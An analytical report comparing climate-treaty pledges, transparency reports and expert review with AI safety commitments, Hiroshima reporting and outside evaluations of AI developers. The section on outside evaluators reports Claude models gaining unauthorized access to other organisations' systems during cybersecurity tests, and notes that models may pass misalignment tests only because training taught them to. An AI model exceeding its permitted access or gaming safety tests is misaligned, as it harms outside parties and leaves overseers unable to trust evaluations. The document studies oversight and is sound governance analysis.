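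After four rounds of consultations, the two sides could not agree on how to end the talks on the features item. Many developing countries wanted to close the item for good, while developed countries wanted to resume in June 2027. It ended without a decision and returns at the next session. The talks on the conference's main political text met similar resistance. The COP31 Presidency's *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026) records calls in those talks for "non-prescriptive" language and no top-down targets. Separately, the parties are due to review the 2018 list of required information in 2027 and 2028.

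Egypt is right that a precise pledge can still be weak. Russia's Kyoto target was a clear number, and Russia met it without trying. But without comparable pledges, analysts have to guess what some of the largest emitters have promised, and their estimates of the ambition gap depend on those guesses. The dispute also suggests that AI negotiators should agree on a format before anyone submits a pledge. By the time climate negotiators discussed common features, every government already had a pledge to defend.

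### Measures for AI, which has no tonne

Climate negotiators can express most pledges in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which lets them add up cuts in different gases. AI risks have no common unit. Nobody can say how many successful safety tests would make up for one stolen model, so a single AI safety score would mostly reflect how its designers chose to weight its components. A pledge therefore has to use narrower measures, and each of the five candidates below leaves something out.

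One possible measure is the share of models that outsiders test before release, which is easy to understand and gives a clear result for each model. But a company that lets outsiders test nine small models and releases its most powerful one untested would score 90 percent. It could also split a model into several variants to raise the count, call a public launch a "preview", or give the testers only two days. Even an honest score of 100 percent doesn't show what the testers found, whether the company acted on their findings, or how it used the model internally before release.

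Four leading developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's safety institute pre-release access. A stronger pledge would specify the testers, the minimum number of days and the kind of access, and cover every model above a certain size.

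**The amount of training compute covered.** Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the closest thing AI has to a tonne of carbon dioxide. It is a physical quantity that regulators already use. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a since-revoked US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that these thresholds don't count the computing power a model uses after training, when it answers questions or works on tasks.

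Developers can make a model more capable when it runs by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times, or use tools and a memory. Ansari estimates that with enough extra computation at this stage, a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. A developer could stay below a threshold by training a smaller model and using more computation to run it, or by fine-tuning an existing model and reusing parts of others.

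This loophole has limits, because *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many of the techniques stop helping after a certain point. It suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from extra computation when they run. Ansari also rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI after training, and finds that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. But none would be adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself, so a pledge about how a government uses AI is much harder to check than one about a commercial service.

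Compute also measures size rather than safety. A developer uses the same number of operations whether it trains a huge model carefully or recklessly. Compute therefore works better for defining which models a pledge covers ("every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations") than as the quantity a party promises to improve.

A pledge to reduce the number of reported incidents would reward companies for not looking for them. If one company investigates every complaint and reports 40 incidents, while another barely investigates and reports five, the second looks safer. A rate per million users has the same flaw as an intensity target, since it can fall while the total rises. A better pledge would be to report every incident of a defined kind within, say, 15 days. Outsiders could then prove a breach whenever a journalist, customer or former employee revealed an incident that the company had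 known about but not reported. They would still not learn of incidents that nobody revealed, or of near misses if the definition left them out.

Companies could pledge to reach set levels of security for their model weights, each protecting against more capable attackers, from amateur hackers up to foreign intelligence services. Theft is a clearly defined danger, and inspectors can test defenses by trying to break in. But a company that grades itself will be tempted to grade generously. It could also prepare one data center for inspection and keep copies of the model elsewhere, so the pledge has to cover every copy. Securing the weights doesn't stop customers from misusing a model through the company's own service, and it becomes irrelevant once the company publishes them. Full public reports would help attackers, so some of the evidence has to stay confidential.

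**Safety spending.** Money is a common unit and accountants know how to audit it, but companies can relabel other costs as safety spending, such as the salaries of ordinary security staff or the cost of filtering offensive content. It also matters what the spending is measured against. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research, including $100 million on safety, and pledges to double its safety budget. If it does so while its total research budget grows to $6 billion, it has kept its pledge even though safety's share has dropped from 5 to 3.3 percent. Spending also doesn't measure results, since a cheap test can be worth more than an expensive research program that finds nothing.

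A pledge to allow outside testing, with compute determining which models it covers, looks like the best place to start. A security level and a duty to report incidents could be separate pledges, because averaging all three into one score would let a company make up for poor security with extra tests. Spending is useful mainly as background.

### Who makes the pledge

Governments control their own armed forces, safety institutes and laws, so they can make specific promises about each. Their pledges at Seoul in 2024 were much vaguer. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation and dialogue on AI (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Nobody could show that a leader had broken such a promise. In a separate ministerial statement, 27 nations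 agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Outsiders could at least notice if those thresholds never appeared.

Companies decide when to train, test and release a model, and they have most of the information a reviewer needs. But a company can merge, change its leadership or rewrite its policy, and it can't make a new competitor follow the same rules.

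Under the Paris Agreement, governments answer for emissions that come mostly from companies and households. They could do the same for AI. For example, a government could pledge that every developer based in its country will let outsiders test its largest models, then pass a law requiring it. Two existing laws do part of this. In the EU, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it.

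Stelling and colleagues note that in California it is legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. Fining companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves also encourages them to write vague rules, and in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment, fines did not make pledges more ambitious. A government that answers for its companies therefore has to set some minimum content for those rules itself.

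A government must also decide which companies its pledge covers. A developer may have its headquarters in one country, train its models in a second and sell them in a third. In the Seoul commitments, a company's "home government" is that of the country where it has its headquarters. If pledges used that definition, a developer could avoid its government's pledge by moving its head office. Governments could prevent this by also covering any large training run on their territory. Some models would then fall under two pledges. Double counting is a serious error when adding up emissions, but it does little harm when two governments require the same safety test.

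For most purposes this third arrangement is the strongest, because governments can make law and the measures apply to the companies developing AI. But it depends on governments being willing to regulate. Until they are, company pledges are the only ones that cover what happens inside the laboratories.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most detailed of the existing company pledges. The UK and Republic of Korea governments published them as an opening paragraph and eight numbered clauses.

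| Part | What each company promises | Main weakness | Could an outsider find it broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France | Says little about how detailed it must be | Yes, on the day of the deadline |
| Opening | Explain publicly any change of approach | Any reason will do | Yes, if it changes course without explanation |
| I | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | No minimum test | Only if it released a model with no assessment at all |
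| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples | The company chooses them | Yes, if they are missing |
| III | Describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds | No minimum safeguards | Only if the description is missing |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and stop if it can't reduce the risk | The company judges its own risk | Rarely, without internal records |
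| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | No amount and no baseline | Almost never |
| VI | Follow clauses I–V and assign roles and "sufficient" resources | "Sufficient" has no definition | Only if it assigned no roles |
| VII | Be open about how it carries out clauses I–VI | Exceptions for risks and trade secrets | Only if it discloses nothing and has no valid exception |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | "Not at all" is a valid answer | Yes, if it gives no explanation |

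Every promise has a named party, since each company signed for itself. No clause has a numerical baseline, and only the promise to publish a framework has a fixed deadline. That promise is also the easiest to check. In November 2025, eight of the twenty companies that had signed still had no published framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

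The commitments cover less than they appear to, because they apply only to frontier AI, meaning models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a literal reading, a company whose best model is slightly behind the leader's has no frontier model and therefore has no obligations. A model could also drop out of scope when a rival releases a better one, even though the older model would be just as dangerous as before. A fixed compute threshold would avoid this, as long as someone updated it.

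In Clause IV, the most demanding promise, companies commit not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds. To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that the model was over the threshold and that the safeguards were inadequate. The commitments require that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Most companies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

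Companies could fix much of this without renegotiating the commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a company, or a professional firm it hires, can translate each vague commitment into "controls", specific steps that a reviewer can check. For clause I, a control might require a dated risk assessment, signed by a named manager, before every release. The reviewer would only have to look for the document. This makes compliance easier to judge, but a company that writes its own controls can choose ones that are easy to meet, and a signed assessment may still be poor.

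### A promise that nobody can review

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, so its content depends on Bessent's description in a television interview.

That description changed during Bessent's remarks, as carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the last might cover only the start of a war.

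The parties to the promise are clear, but most of its terms are not. Nobody has defined "major" or "involved", and "involved" could describe a general who studies the evidence for an hour or a soldier who approves a list of targets in two seconds. Bessent used the term "super intelligence", which the two leaders had agreed in September to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the term is only a new name for AI, the promise covers all military AI, but if it means systems far beyond human ability, the promise may not cover any weapon now in use. The promise has no start date, and neither government has said whether any of its current systems would have to change. Udinmwen (2026) also notes, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side has explained how the understanding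 will work.

Compliance with even a clear text would be hard to verify, because the evidence would be in secret military records. But the two governments could specify which weapons the text covers, what a human must do before an attack, and what record the military must keep. Each government would then know what it had asked of the other, and critics at home could ask whether their own military had issued matching orders. IISD gives a cautionary example from environmental policy. Supporters of the New York Declaration on Forests made promises in speeches but had no system for reporting on them, and many of those promises went unmet.

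## Reporting and outside review

Even a precise pledge has little force unless the party reports on it and someone else checks the report. Under the Paris Agreement, expert teams check reports from rich and poor countries alike, but they may not judge whether a country is doing enough. AI companies can publish reports through the Hiroshima reporting framework, but nobody checks them. A few leading developers have begun to let outside evaluators see their internal records. These evaluators see much more than climate reviewers do and may openly disagree with the company, but they can work only at companies that let them in.

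### What a climate transparency report contains

UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* lists four kinds of information in these reports:

- an inventory of the country's greenhouse gas emissions and removals
- the information needed to track progress towards its pledge
- climate impacts and adaptation
- support in the form of money, technology and training

The inventory is mostly multiplication. For each source of emissions, officials multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases:

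emissions = activity × emission factor

If a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it reports 24 million tonnes of emissions. If another country reports only 12 million tonnes for the same amount of coal, reviewers can work out that it used a factor of 1.2 and ask why. They have no similar way to check a company's description of how carefully it tests its AI models.

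For the second part, each government chooses its own indicators, such as total emissions or the share of renewable electricity, and reports the current status of each. It also describes its climate policies, estimates where possible how much each one reduces emissions, and projects future emissions. Wealthy countries must also report the support they have given to other countries.

Much of the work on the first biennial transparency reports was new to the people who had to write them. About 80 practitioners from 37 countries met in Bangkok in 2025 to compare their experiences, and the German development agency GIZ summarized the meeting in *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). Many developing countries had published a comprehensive inventory document for the first time, and several governments had made their first emissions projections. These projections can help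 a government choose its next target, although in most countries different experts write the report and the pledge.

The figures are old by the time anyone reviews them. Developing countries provided data up to 2022 in reports due at the end of 2024, and the practitioners counted this as progress.

### The expert review and the question stage

The UN climate secretariat puts together a review team, which either visits the country or works from a central location. A developing country that needs flexibility may choose a central review. The team reads the report and sends questions, which the country has two weeks to answer, or three if it needs flexibility. The country then has one month to comment on the draft review, or three months with flexibility. These limits come from the common rules, according to the draft version of UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of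 biennial transparency reports* (2026).

The team checks the inventory, the information on progress and the support that wealthy countries have provided. It looks at adaptation only if the country asks. When a country has left out mandatory information, the team recommends that it supply it next time. For some requirements, a country that has claimed flexibility receives a milder "encouragement" instead.

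Other governments then send written questions, and the country answers them at the UN climate talks, in a session called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". The practitioners in Bangkok disagreed about its value. One called it among the best sessions at the talks because it focuses on carrying out policies, while others questioned what it added to the expert review. Practitioners also complained about the number of questions, and GIZ records a suggestion that governments limit how many they ask. Another suggestion was that governments take a "positive vibes" approach, since the purpose is to share experience. Governments that did both would be unlikely to ask why a country is about to miss its target.

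### The record by November 2026

Nearly two years after the deadline, governments had submitted 140 first reports. Review teams had completed 112 expert reviews, and 80 countries had reached the question stage, according to the UNFCCC draft text from Antalya.

| Stage | Countries | Share of first reports |
|---|---|---|
| First report submitted | 140 | 100% |
| Expert review | 112 | 80% |
| Question stage | 80 | 57% |

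About 55 parties had submitted nothing. Some of them were not late, because the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. Many countries in these two groups did report, and they made up 27 of the 91 developing countries that had done so by June 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026).

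Twenty-eight countries had reported but had no completed review by mid-November. Any advice they get will probably come too late to improve their second reports, which are due at the end of December. In Bangkok, practitioners had already asked the secretariat to shorten the wait between a team's review week and the publication of its findings. Money is part of the problem. The lead reviewers, who head the teams, noted that the secretariat's plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depend on extra contributions. To save effort, the secretariat has tried reviewing a group of the least developed countries together, in Kigali in May 2026.

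The recurring problems concern how countries report more than what they do about emissions. Some countries leave out tables or use the wrong format. Some choose indicators unconnected to the target in their pledge, so reviewers have to ask which ones count. Others report on their current and next pledges in the same document, and reviewers have to work out which figures belong to which pledge. Correcting these problems is worthwhile because nobody can judge progress without the required information, but it reveals little about whether a policy is working.

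The rules for conditional pledges restrict reviewers further. Many countries whose targets depend on foreign support don't say what support they would need. Under the draft guidance, reviewers should ask for this information but should not assess whether the conditions were met. The country does that itself. If it reports that it received too little support, reviewers leave the conditional target out of their assessment unless the country wants it included.

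A country that pledged to cut emissions by 10 percent on its own and 30 percent with support can report that the money it received was not enough. Reviewers can then assess its progress towards 10 percent, but they are not allowed to check whether the money would have paid for a larger cut, so they cannot confirm the country's claim even if it is true.

This restriction adds to the ban on judging whether a pledge is adequate. Outsiders face neither restriction. Once a report is public, an independent analyst can use it to show that a country is off course, as Elliott did for the G20. Much of the reports' value may come from people with no official role in the review.

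### The burden on poorer countries

The synthesis of governments' experiences draws on ten submissions from countries and groups, and on what developing countries wrote in their reports. More than 20 countries told the UNFCCC that they depend on a handful of trained experts and a small central team. If one or two people leave, a government can lose much of what it learned from the first report. More than 20 also rely heavily on international consultants for technical work such as compiling inventories and projecting emissions, so a country may pay for a good report and still be unable to write the next one.

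Funding often arrives late and for one project at a time. Countries described long, complicated applications to the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that helps pay for the reports, and the delays disrupted their planning. Officials also struggled with English-language instructions and reporting software. Small island states complained that the reporting tools suit large emitters. An island with one power station and a few thousand cars has to fit its data into tables designed for much bigger economies.

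Even so, more than 20 countries said that the work improved coordination between ministries and made it easier to track their pledges. One government plans to use the review to improve its projections and rely less on flexibility. These governments were describing their own experience, and some were also asking for money to continue, so they had reason to report both progress and hardship. Still, the claim is plausible, because a ministry that has to produce an inventory every two years must at least find out who has the data.

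### What companies report under the Hiroshima framework

The Hiroshima framework, launched in February 2025, has no equivalent of the expert team or the question stage. The OECD publishes companies' answers to its questionnaire in full without checking them.

The first version of the HAIP reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk assessment, security, public information about models, internal governance, labels for AI-generated content, safety research and wider benefits to society. The OECD had published 19 reports by the beginning of May 2025 and 24 by late November, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Nine reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. The OECD later counted 25 for the whole year.

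Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and only one concentrated on models. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as users of somebody else's model. Companies had told the OECD that they didn't know which perspective to take. Because the organisations were in effect answering different questions, a reader can't use the reports to tell which of two companies tests its models more thoroughly.

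Many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", so companies said, for example, that they had privacy policies but gave few details of what the policies required. Most described processes without making clear which were in use and which were only planned. They mentioned safety evaluations and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test results.

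Some of the companies best able to give details gave fewer. Bogen and colleagues found that several developers of the largest models, which face intense public scrutiny, relied on links to documents they had already published. Linking saves work, and the documents may be good, but a company can edit a linked page at any time, so next year's reader can't be sure what this year's report contained.

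The questionnaire also did not specify which readers companies should address, although customers, regulators, researchers and rival companies need different information. Even of the 17 organisations that helped to design it, fewer than half submitted a report. Companies that took part often found it useful internally because they had to settle who was responsible for what, much as climate ministries did.

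Bogen and colleagues recommend more figures, a mix of fixed and open questions, and a minimum level of detail for each answer. They also want companies to disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found. Companies may resist. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected.

### What version 2.0 changed

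The OECD launched a new version of the reporting form in late May 2026. According to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. The new form separates organisations that develop models from those that build applications or use them, and it includes questions about AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks on their own.

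Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. More than 50 had promised at the launch to use the new form, so at least 20 of them had yet to do so. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next full analysis but will now include those received by 15 January 2027. Only early results are available so far.

Asking every company the same question makes it possible to calculate how many follow a given practice, which nobody could do reliably when each company chose its own question. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) counts 26 organisations that build or use agents. Of these, 20 report specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessments that include the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. An agent with access to a bank account poses a different danger from one that can only draft emails, so the low number points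 to a weakness in either the organisations' practices or their reports.

The new version makes organisations' claims easier to compare but no easier to verify, because a ticked box is still the organisation's own claim. If every organisation ticks the box for red teaming, the OECD can report 100 percent adoption without knowing whether the testers worked for a day or a year.

Trying to attract small businesses also has a drawback. The organizations that promised to report include OpenAI, Microsoft and a preparatory school. Wide participation may spread good habits, but the gravest risks come from a few developers, and we learn little about those developers from a rising number of reports.

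### What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

Some AI companies now invite outsiders to examine their safety claims directly. The most detailed public record concerns Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses how likely the company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic divides this argument into eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known problems is low. A reviewer can test each claim separately, which makes the argument easier to check than a general assurance that a company takes safety seriously.

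METR had reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic report, from February, about the danger of AI automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found that Anthropic had not shown this. The company had relied on an internal survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on other evidence, including its tests of the model. It published one review of the report as received and another that took account of planned corrections, so readers can see what changed after the outside review.

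In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's verdict on that section of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. The confidential version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

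METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) two weeks later, after seeing extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A review of a safety framework most needs to produce this kind of finding, because it concerns whether a company has noticed that its own rules now require more of it.

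METR agreed with the company's main conclusion all three times, so a review limited to "agree" or "disagree" would have left out almost everything of interest. The agreement also does not prove that the company is right, since METR itself doubts the available methods.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting records for METR in August found transcripts the search had missed, which led to a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. It might have found the fourth incident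 anyway, but it did so while responding to an outside request.

Reporting and review still require a shared idea of what counts as evidence. Climate reviewers can disagree about a coal plant's emission factor, but they know what it measures. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they rarely make standardized claims that could be shown to be true or false. A model may also do well on a test for misalignment simply because its training taught it to pass.

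### Access, redaction and publication

The terms of these reviews have changed quickly. For the October review, METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that their conclusions did not change while the company reviewed the text. Because of the veto, readers still had to trust that Anthropic would have allowed an unfavorable review to be published.

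On 15 October, Anthropic announced broader terms for future work. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR evaluators have moved into its offices with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

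In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Paris expert review | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the review happens | The treaty requires it | The company agreed to it | The company agreed to it |
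| What reviewers see | The country's report and its answers to questions | Nearly what an employee sees | What the agreed scope allows |
| What they may conclude | Whether the report follows the rules, and how far the country has got | Whether the company's risk assessment is right | Their own findings within the scope |
| What the other side can do before publication | Comment on the draft | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

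Climate reviewers have a firmer right to do their work than METR has at Anthropic, but they have little freedom in what they can conclude, whereas METR has much more. A country that has joined the Paris Agreement and submitted a report can't skip the review, while a company can decline to sign a review agreement. The AI arrangements also cover only a few companies, and a reassuring review of a company that volunteered is not evidence about one that did not.

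### Choices for an AI system

AI developers' reports should use fixed questions for facts that can be counted and free text for the rest. A developer might have to state how many models above a certain size it released in the past six months, how many of them outsiders tested first, and for how many days. An answer such as "four released, three tested, for 5, 12 and 20 days" fits on one line, and a reviewer can check it against contracts and release dates. The developer can then explain in its own words why outsiders did not test the fourth. The Hiroshima reports lack such figures, so readers can compare little in them. The island states' experience shows the problem with requiring the same detailed form from everyone, so only developers of the largest models should have to file the full report, and the rest should file a much shorter one.

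The timing also has to differ from Paris. METR's November review covered models from July, a lag that is long for AI even though it would be short for climate reporting. On a two-year cycle, most reviews would cover models that companies had already replaced. A short report before each major release and a fuller one every six months would suit the industry better, if reviewers could keep up.

Whoever chooses and pays the reviewers can influence them, even without meaning to. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it is paying the consulting firm Accenture, the biggest corporate user of its coding tool, to evaluate its models. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's announcement,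 *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and says the company would prefer pooled or government money. METR has a milder version of the problem because it uses model access and computing credits from companies it has assessed. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence.

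Developers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to the computing power they use, and a public body could assign the reviewers. A company could not then replace a critical reviewer with a friendlier one. The Paris system already separates paying for reviews from choosing reviewers, because the secretariat assembles the review teams, but its reviews depend on uncertain contributions. A fixed levy would provide steadier funding.

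Choosing reviewers is harder across borders. China is unlikely to give an American nonprofit free access to its laboratories, and the United States would probably not admit Chinese inspectors to its own. National safety institutes could instead review the companies in their own countries, using common questions, and exchange their conclusions. That would be weaker than an international review, because an institute might protect its country's leading company. It could still be a start if institutes occasionally repeated one another's tests on models that were already public.

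Redactions are a manageable problem as long as readers learn how they affect a review's conclusions. Under the terms of its November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement that it omits no important information beyond what it points out. Suppose a reviewer judges a company's security adequate based on ten tests, and the company removes two from the public version. Readers lose little if the verdict would stand without those two, but if it depends on them, readers should know that they are taking the reviewer's word for it.

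An AI agreement should give every reviewer the right to make such a statement, even when the company removes the details. Reviewers also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) describes the six levels of confidentiality it uses, from public information to information restricted even within the organisation. Without rules like these, companies would have good reason to withhold the most useful evidence. Delaying publication can also be legitimate while a company repairs a security flaw, but the delay needs a fixed limit. Otherwise, the company could postpone an embarrassing finding until it no longer mattered.

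Finally, reviewers need permission to reach substantive conclusions. They could assess whether a party did what it pledged, whether its evidence supports its claims, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Paris reviewers can partly assess the first. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider can also assess the second, even while agreeing with the company about the risk. The third requires judging how much danger the public should bear, and governments may reasonably want to make that judgment themselves. They would have much less reason to stop a reviewer from reporting that a company's evidence does not support its conclusion, and an agreement that forbade this would repeat the main weakness of the climate review.

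## Comparing and scoring pledges

The public can't learn from the Paris process which countries are doing well, since reviewers may not judge pledges and the global stocktake covers only the world as a whole. The parties would have to agree on how much each country should do before they could rank countries. Setting their own pledges lets them avoid that argument, and China and its allies still oppose comparing pledges. The UN secretariat is also poorly suited to ranking the governments it works for.

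Research groups and campaigners score the pledges instead. Climate Action Tracker began rating countries in 2009, six years before the Paris Agreement. Several groups now score AI companies similarly, and their results depend heavily on whether they look at what a company has written or what it has done.

### How Climate Action Tracker rates a country

The tracker originally compared only a government's target with its fair share of the global effort. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) gives two reasons for replacing that method. Targets mean little without policies, and a poor country could get a good rating while its emissions kept rising. The tracker now uses two yardsticks:

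- **Modelled domestic pathway:** the emissions a country would have if the world met its temperature goal at the lowest total cost
- **Fair share:** the emissions a country may claim, given such things as its wealth and its past emissions

A rich country's fair share of emissions is usually lower than its domestic pathway and may have to fall to around zero within a decade. The tracker expects such a country to follow the domestic pathway at home and pay for further cuts abroad. Many poorer countries have a fair share above their domestic pathway, so they need outside support to follow it.

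| What the tracker rates | Yardstick |
|---|---|
| Current policies | Whichever of the two gives the better rating |
| Target for emissions at home, including any part that depends on foreign support | Modelled domestic pathway |
| Target a government would meet with its own resources, at home or abroad | Fair share |
| Money for emission cuts in other countries, where relevant | Amount relative to fair share, trend, future promises, and funding of fossil fuels abroad |

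Each element gets one of five grades, from "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible" down to "critically insufficient". The tracker averages the two target grades, then averages the result with the policy grade. A good finance grade can make up for a weak fair-share target. A country that falls between two grades gets the lower one. Net-zero promises don't count, because the tracker considers the near term decisive.

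The 2021 ratings of Japan and Ethiopia show how this works. If the best grade is worth 5 points and the worst 1, Japan had 4 for its domestic target, 3 for its fair-share target and 3 for its policies. Its finance grade was only 1, but this did not lower its overall rating because only the better of the finance and fair-share grades counts.

- Japan: targets (4 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3.5; overall (3.5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3.25, rounded down to 3, "insufficient"
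- Ethiopia: targets (2 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.5; overall (3.5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4.25, rounded down to 4, "almost sufficient"

Ethiopia scored higher even though the tracker expected its emissions to keep rising. The country had done little to cause climate change and had few resources, so it received the maximum score for fairness.

Some governments set targets that their policies already beat. The tracker disregards such targets in its warming projections. In its country ratings, it grades targets and policies separately, so good policies don't hide a weak target. A country with 4 points for its policies and 2 for each target gets 3 overall, and could raise that score by updating its targets.

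If a country has no unconditional target, Climate Action Tracker rates its policies instead, so a government could in principle score better with no target than with a weak one. The tracker's *CAT rating methodology* says that the overall rating can take such circumstances into account.

### The dispute over fair shares

There are several defensible ways to divide the remaining emissions. Suppose two countries can emit another 40 tonnes between them. Country A has 100 people and has already emitted 60 tonnes, while Country B has 300 people and has emitted 20.

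| Rule | Country A may still emit | Country B may still emit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts per person from now on | 10 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Equal amounts per person, including past emissions | −30 tonnes | 70 tonnes |

Under the second rule, the two countries share 120 tonnes of past and future emissions. Country A's quarter is 30 tonnes, but it has already emitted 60. Even if it stopped emitting today, it would still owe Country B 30 tonnes' worth of cuts. Other rules are based on which countries can best afford to cut emissions, have the cheapest cuts available, or still need to escape poverty.

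The tracker combines the results of many published studies into a range for each country instead of choosing one rule. Ritz (2022), in *Towards a methodology for specifying states' mitigation obligations*, judges the tracker's tool the best available way to divide a carbon budget fairly. But the range depends on which studies researchers happened to publish, and averaging several moral views doesn't settle which one is right.

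*Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown*, published by the CVF-V20 group of climate-vulnerable countries, scores countries using a single equity framework and finds that most parties to the Paris Agreement are doing their fair share for 1.5 °C. The world as a whole can still be far off course, because most countries are small emitters. The result suits the group that published it, just as a method based only on cost would suit rich countries with large past emissions.

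Other scorers mostly measure something else. The Climate Change Performance Index (CCPI) bases 40 percent of a country's score on emissions, 20 percent on renewable energy, and the rest on energy use and climate policy. Experts from each country rate its climate policy. A country can therefore do well in one system and badly in another even if neither scorer has made a mistake.

### Whether ratings move governments

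There is little direct evidence that these ratings change what governments do. Climate Action Tracker finds that climate action has essentially stalled for five years, despite its regular ratings. Governments might have done even less without the ratings, but nobody has a similar group of unrated countries to compare them with. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, grades from other players raised targets and pledges more than they raised contributions.

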